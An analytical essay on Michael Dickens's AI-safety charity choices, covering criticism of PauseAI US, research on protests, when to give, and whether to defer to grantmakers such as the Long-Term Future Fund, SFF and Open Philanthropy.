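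Both men relied on examples that suited them, and a few famous cases can't show how often insiders succeed. Dickens suggested that a larger donor could pay for a proper study of insiders' track record. Another commenter pointed out that many people who cared about safety had left OpenAI, and presumably would have stayed if they had expected to be in that meeting. By 2025 Dickens had become warier of insiders. He wrote that a large minority of people in AI safety were predictably making things worse.

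### Is PauseAI US honest and competent enough?

The harshest criticism of PauseAI US came from the head of the AI Safety and Governance Fund, Dickens's first choice. The commenter was almost certainly Mikhail Samin, since Dickens had described the fund as a one-man organisation run by him. He thought PauseAI US would probably do more harm than good, and said that if Dickens had to support one of the two PauseAI groups, it should be PauseAI Global.

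Samin's main example was a protest in February 2024 against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". According to Samin, OpenAI was only helping a defence research agency with open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. He said most of the protesters had come because of existential risk, and that those he spoke to felt deceived when they learned the details. He also said that PauseAI's website had once made an exaggerated claim about AI and hacking, which PauseAI Global's leaders corrected after he raised it.

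Dickens had already read an exchange between Samin and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US about the protest. He agreed that the message was misleading and said that deliberate deception would nearly rule out an organisation. But he did not think Elmore had meant to deceive anyone, and he thought both of them had handled the argument badly. He came away with a slightly lower opinion of PauseAI US and of Samin's work, but did not change his ranking.

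Samin's criticism seems unlikely to come from rivalry. In the same comment he recommended MIRI as the default choice for donors, and told Dickens that Samin's own fund had received less support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund than the post implied, which should count against it. Samin had also dealt with PauseAI's people directly, while Dickens relied on the exchange, a podcast and a light reading of their materials. Dickens is right that one mistake is weak evidence of a habit, but he was more forgiving here than with the Center for Long-Term Resilience, where a few weak reports led him to distrust work he had not seen.

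### What he learned about protests and letters

Dickens tried to fill the gap in his evidence in April 2025, when he reviewed the strongest research he could find on protests. A simple comparison between places with large and small protests would not prove much, because large crowds tend to gather where people already support the cause. The studies he had cited in 2024 get around this by using the weather. Rain keeps some people at home, and it has nothing to do with local politics. If a cause later does better in places where the day was dry, the protests probably helped. Researchers can then estimate the effect of each additional protester:

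effect per protester = (support in dry places − support in wet places) / (attendance in dry places − attendance in wet places)

Suppose, with invented figures, that protests average 1,000 people in dry towns and 600 in rainy ones, and that the cause later wins 0.2 percentage points more of the vote in the dry towns. Each additional 100 protesters would then add 0.05 points. The method assumes that rain affects votes only through the protest. It also needs many towns protesting on the same day, which may be why the best evidence comes from nationwide movements.

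Dickens reported that protesters' positions were slightly more popular where it had not rained, and that several studies of different movements had found the same pattern. After his review he was fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help, but he found no good evidence on small ones, the kind PauseAI US holds. The evidence on disruptive protests was mixed, and this strengthened his doubts about Stop AI, which blocks traffic and the entrances to OpenAI's offices. He thought blocking the offices was morally justified but probably not very effective.

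The research on large protests is more relevant than it may seem, because Dickens thinks most of the value of small protests lies in the slim chance that they will grow. If that chance is *p*, the expected value of the protests is

*p* × (value of a large movement) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a small one)

The weather studies help to estimate the value of a large movement but not *p*, and Dickens had little other evidence about it. The protests had no big visible effects in the following year. He had expected this but still counted it as weak evidence against them.

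In September 2025 he published a report for Rethink Priorities on AI policy and advocacy. He compared many kinds of work and chose four favourites, two on x-risk and two on making AI good for animals. He left out protests because he preferred political advocacy in principle. Two months later he still chose a protest group, because he found lobbying harder to judge. Most information about lobbying comes from the lobbyists, and he did not trust them to assess themselves. This reasoning favours work that outsiders can see, whether or not it does the most good.

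PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns gave him another reason to choose it. In May 2025 the group had asked supporters to write to members of Congress against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and later in favour of the AI Risk Evaluation Act. His own cost-effectiveness analysis suggested that such campaigns were valuable, and he believed nobody else was running them. He now thought they might be the group's most important work. He said this had not occurred to him the year before, although his 2024 review had mentioned that PauseAI US organised volunteers to write to Congress. He had known about the letters but had not thought them important, so his main reason for favouring the group had changed.

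In November 2025, no grantmaker supported PauseAI US, and Dickens ranked it highly partly because it was so short of funds. Alexander's 2026 complaint about the swing toward pause campaigns suggests that the approach was attracting more interest. If that interest has brought in more funding, the argument for PauseAI US is weaker.

### When to give, and when to end a pause

An essay on Philosophical Multicore in October 2026 took up the choice between giving now and giving later, a problem that Dickens had spent eight years trying to model. A simple version, which is not his, shows what is at stake. Let *r* be the yearly return on invested money, *h* the chance that advanced AI arrives within the year and makes the gift useless, and *g* the yearly change in how much good a dollar can do. Waiting a year is better if

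(1 + *r*)(1 − *h*)(1 + *g*) > 1

In a 2024 comment, Dickens guessed there was a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. At that rate, a donor earning a 5% return should wait unless giving opportunities are getting worse by more than about 2.6% a year. If the chance were instead 20% a year, opportunities would have to improve by 19% a year to justify waiting. Neglected advocacy is also likely to become less valuable per dollar as other donors arrive, which is another reason to give early.

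Dickens still favoured a pause in August 2026. In 2024 he had calculated that a 100-year delay would lose about 0.00003% of the volume of the universe that people can reach, if that region will be usable for another billion years. He was answering the argument that delay wastes the future because the region is shrinking. On his figures, a delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk of extinction only slightly.

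A commenter challenged the assumption behind this calculation, that misaligned AI would destroy the value of the future. The commenter argued that such AIs might be conscious and build a flourishing civilisation, and that during a long delay billions of people would die of old age when AI-driven medicine might have saved them. Dickens said this was a better argument for going faster than any he had considered. He replied that AI was unlikely to feel happiness by default, since it had not evolved as animals had, and that even a conscious AI would probably pursue something other than happiness. He admitted that he had not examined this view closely, because it was standard among AI safety advocates.

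*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a pause might never end. The conditions for resuming could take decades to meet. Computing power would build up in the meantime, so AI might leap forward as soon as the pause ended, and fear of that leap could persuade governments to keep extending the pause. Dickens accepted in 2024 that rules might outlast their purpose, but he thought the risk worth taking and doubted that the rules could last for something like a thousand years. He also expected a pause to reduce demand for AI chips, which would slow the build-up of computing power.

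By September 2026 he expected the opposite, a pause that ends too soon. Both fears arise because there is no agreed test for when advanced AI is safe to build. Alexander had asked in 2024 whether pause campaigners had a plan for using the time they won. If Dickens's later prediction is right, that question matters as much to his choice of charity as the chance of winning a pause.

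## Why does he not leave the choice to the Long-Term Future Fund or another grantmaker?

A donor who does not want to spend 200 hours choosing a charity can give to a grantmaker, which chooses projects to fund with donors' money. Its staff can work on the problem all year, compare many applicants at once, and find out which of them other funders are about to support. In Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, the staff of the Emerging Challenges Fund promise to look into each organisation's budget, record and other funding so that donors don't have to. The fund, which covers catastrophic risks from technologies such as AI, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each, and even a day of research would be hard to justify for a gift of that size.

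Dickens has found that charities tell grantmakers more than they tell private donors. In March 2026, in *MichaelDickens's Quick takes*, his thread of short posts, he recalled that before he gave $20,000 to REG in 2015, some of the organisations he contacted never replied and many of the others gave shallow answers. A few months later he took a philanthropy class at Stanford in which each group of students had $20,000 to grant, and this time the charities were eager to help. Stanford's name may have impressed them as much as the word "grantmaker" did. He has considered writing to charities as the Greatest Happiness Fund, his name for his donor-advised fund, but finds the idea a little manipulative. As a private donor, he got no answer when he asked the AI Policy Institute, which runs opinion polls, about its finances in 2024, and he reported in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* that Palisade had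 not answered a similar question.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its managers pooled donations and chose among applications, mostly from individuals, independent researchers and new projects. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the usual grant at $5,000 to $200,000. By August 2026 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the organisation that houses it. The average grant was about $42,000, which is about the size of Dickens's planned gift for 2025.

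One of the fund's grantmakers wrote in a forum comment that the fund mainly gave seed money to long shots, especially in AI safety, and hoped larger funders would take over funding the projects that worked. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* lists more specific purposes, including support for technical researchers outside the major AI companies and for people moving into the field. Its author estimated that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years of work.

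Donors could not easily check how well the managers chose. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a departing chair acknowledged in 2023 that the wider community had fairly little insight into the fund's operations. The bulletin's $3 million figure for the fund's 2025 giving is an estimate, because the fund had not posted a payout report for a long time.

On 11 August 2026 the LTFF's managers announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explained that donors had trusted them to spend the money as intended, so they preferred to close the fund rather than hand it over. A donor who delegates to a fund is trusting particular people, and has to decide again when they leave. The managers planned to oversee up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons.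 The rest was to go to the first grants of a successor fund, which, according to *Transformative AI Fund* (2026), covers governance as well as technical safety. The new fund started with about $1 million, and EA Funds aims to publish quarterly reports on its grants, which should make it easier to judge than the LTFF was.

Dickens did not name the LTFF in his 2024 or 2025 write-up, or in his quick takes on the Effective Altruism Forum. He mentioned it favourably in a 2025 quick take on LessWrong. He had looked briefly for grantmakers with a financial interest in AI, and had found conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Manifund, but none at the LTFF. He did not criticise the LTFF by name in any of these writings, so his refusal to delegate is not a judgement of that fund.

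Dickens complained in 2024 that most grantmakers focused on technical research, which would fit the LTFF's account of its own work. Another writer on the forum recommended the fund especially to people who were "less optimistic about policy", the opposite of Dickens's position. But Dickens did not say whether he had considered the fund.

### Founders Pledge and Open Philanthropy

In 2024 Dickens wanted an expert to choose for him. The only grantmaker he found with current recommendations on AI policy was Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving away part of their wealth. He discovered its list after spending a lot of time on his own research, and its seven picks included his three least favourite of the 28 organisations he reviewed.

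That is unlikely to be an accident. Someone who drew seven names blindly from his list would include the bottom three only about 1% of the time:

(7 × 6 × 5) / (28 × 27 × 26) ≈ 0.011

The overlap would be even less likely if Founders Pledge had shared Dickens's standards and only made some mistakes. Its staff probably saw the qualities he disliked as strengths.

Dickens said he would not fund five organisations, including the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government and think tanks. He looked at six pieces of AI work that Horizon highlighted, and judged three perhaps marginally useful, one irrelevant and two likely harmful. One of them was an article against worrying about existential risk. He concluded, with only 55% credence, that the world would be better off without Horizon. Six published pieces reveal little about what fellows do inside government, but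 a grantmaker could ask about that.

Dickens distrusted Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, more firmly. As a rule of thumb, he did not want to fund anything it had funded, because he was 80% confident that it had bad judgement on AI policy. He thought it favoured groups that behaved respectably and played down existential risk, and that it would not support anyone who worked against AI companies. In an earlier quick take, he had also pointed to its ties with Anthropic, in which its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested. About a year before that, he had considered Open Philanthropy the gold standard for analysis.

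For a fuller explanation, he cited Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and had replied to that quick take. Habryka thought the problem went well beyond Anthropic. He said Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was even slightly right of centre, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party, and that this refusal pushed AI policy groups toward one side of politics. He said it also avoided people who might say something controversial but seldom told them so, so applicants had to work out the rules from who lost funding. Habryka listed many organisations and thinkers he admired who, he believed, could no longer get its money for the work they thought most important.

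Habryka warned that he was speculating about motives that people had reason to hide. He also had a stake in the matter, since Lightcone was on his list. Unlike Dickens, he thought Open Philanthropy had no relationship with OpenAI left to protect after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, and did not much mind if people criticised OpenAI.

Dickens also cited another user's reply to Habryka, which bears more directly on policy. The user reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain AI risk plainly to policy-makers. But the user was less bothered than Habryka by ordinary political caution, and credited Open Philanthropy with building the field and starting the careers of some leaders in policy.

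Both comments are testimony without supporting documents. Dickens's own reviews contain some contrary evidence. Open Philanthropy gave $9 million to the Center for AI Safety, which drafted SB 1047 and organised the best-known public statement that AI could cause extinction. Those grants may have come before the change that Habryka described, since he said the funder had supported almost everyone on his list in 2022, directly or indirectly. The rule of thumb therefore needs a cutoff date, because applying it to every past grant would exclude many of the people Habryka was defending.

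The LTFF was also on Habryka's list, and Habryka had made grants for it. So the comment Dickens used against the largest funder counts, if anything, in the LTFF's favour.

### A higher bar for trust

In his 2025 quick take on LessWrong, Dickens wrote that he found it hard to trust that AI safety people cared about AI safety. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had all spoken of safety, but he thought all four companies had greatly increased the danger. He had also believed that Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, existed to reduce existential risk, until he learned that it did not and had been open about this. He guessed that for every organisation as candid as Epoch, at least three only pretended to care.

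He gave no count to support that ratio. A researcher at Google DeepMind replied that many safety staff there and at other AI companies had entered the field because of existential risk. The researcher would be "completely shocked" if half of them were not highly motivated to reduce it, and thought Dickens was confusing disagreements about facts with differences in values. People who want to prevent extinction can still disagree about which risks are most likely or whether a pause would help.

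Dickens answered by distinguishing people who are insincere, people who care but make excuses for what they wanted to do anyway, and people who care but make mistakes. He conceded that these are hard to tell apart from the outside, and that people may not know which kind they are. In the original post, he had also warned readers that they might not be able to trust him, because he cares about future people and animals in ways they may not share.

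The grantmaker he trusted most in 2025 was SFF, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF asks several recommenders to estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, then uses software to combine their estimates. Dickens had found a financial conflict of interest at SFF and none at the LTFF, so avoiding such conflicts was evidently not his main criterion. He more likely trusted SFF because he agrees with Tallinn about priorities. Tallinn's list includes speed limits on AI development and off-switches, and Dickens has endorsed MIRI's call for an "off switch".

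Dickens's stated obstacle was that SFF makes no recommendations for individual donors. It comes close, though, by publishing a list of grantees that could use more money. In 2025 it was also matching gifts to some of them, including up to $900,000 for Palisade. Dickens used the list as evidence that Palisade had room for more funding. Donors can also read *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who has been an SFF recommender three times. Dickens had quoted Mowshowitz with approval in his review of Horizon, so he already had an adviser whose reasoning he partly shared.

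### Why a grantmaker might refuse what a donor should fund

Grantmakers have reasons for caution other than cowardice or greed. The user who accused Open Philanthropy of blocking advocates expected it to reply that the advocates were too inexperienced and could do too much damage. The user accepted that few people understood both advanced AI and politics, and that some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm. Dickens himself wrote that bad policy work can backfire. The LTFF grantmaker who described the fund's long shots said that, across the whole field, it can be hard to tell whether a project helps or harms.

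A large funder also has more to lose. Coefficient Giving works on about a dozen causes, and a scandal over an AI protest could hurt its grantees in all of them, whereas a private donor has no other grantees to harm. US tax law penalises private foundations that earmark grants for lobbying, although they may give general support to charities that lobby. PauseAI US could therefore be a good choice for Dickens but a poor one for a big foundation, even if both agreed about its work.

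The shortage of good evaluators is an argument for pooling money. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi quotes Habryka's warning to rich donors: "The world's best people don't want to evaluate grants for you in-particular." Habryka has helped distribute more than $150 million, and Lightcone Commons is his attempt to let many donors share evaluators. Habryka is promoting his own platform, but his point applies even more to someone giving $40,000, who cannot hire an evaluator.

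### Can an unqualified donor overrule specialists?

In 2024 Dickens contradicted himself about whether he was qualified to judge policy organizations. While explaining why he chose policy over research, he wrote that he was "qualified enough to evaluate policy orgs". Later in the same post he said he was not qualified and would have liked an expert to do it. Perhaps he meant that he could tell whether a group took extinction seriously, but not whether its meetings with officials achieved anything. A donor can learn a group's views by reading, but judging the effect of its meetings takes specialists' contacts and experience, which an hour or two of review cannot replace.

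A simple model, which is not his, shows when specialists' skill makes up for different priorities. Suppose a fund spends a share *s* of its money on policy and the rest on research. Let a dollar for policy do *a* times as much good as a dollar for research, and let the fund's staff choose projects *k* times as well as Dickens does in either field. If he would otherwise give everything to policy, delegating does more good when

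*k* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *a*) > 1

In his 2024 model, *a* was about 3, or above 1,000 with more pessimistic inputs. The table shows how skilled the fund's staff would need to be.

| Share of the fund's money spent on policy | Skill needed if *a* is 3 | Skill needed if *a* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times his | 1,000 times his |
| 20% | 2.1 times his | 5 times his |
| 50% | 1.5 times his | 2 times his |

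On his main estimate, then, a fund that spent four-fifths of its money on research would still be the better choice if its staff chose slightly more than twice as well as he does. Full-time specialists with access to private information could plausibly do that. On the pessimistic estimate, a fund that supported only research would be the worse choice at any plausible level of skill. The model also assumes that no grant does harm. If Dickens is right that some policy groups make extinction more likely, skilled staff who favour those groups would do more damage than less skilled ones.

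His case for choosing alone is therefore strongest where he and the grantmaker want different things. If a specialist gives little weight to future generations, or wants AI soon for the sake of people alive today, that person's expertise is no reason for Dickens to change his own values. But much of his disagreement with Open Philanthropy and Founders Pledge seems to be about methods, such as whether blunt talk of extinction persuades officials. That is a factual question, and people who deal with officials should know more about it than he does. The opinion polls he relies on give him some evidence, but less about what works in a private meeting with a legislator.

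Dickens's choice not to defer to grantmakers is hardest to justify for SFF, because he trusts its priorities more than any other grantmaker's. By his account, no grantmaker, including SFF, supported PauseAI US in November 2025. PauseAI US may never have applied. But if SFF's recommenders had considered it and said no, a difference in goals probably wouldn't explain their decision, and Dickens would have had good reason to ask them why before sending $40,000.
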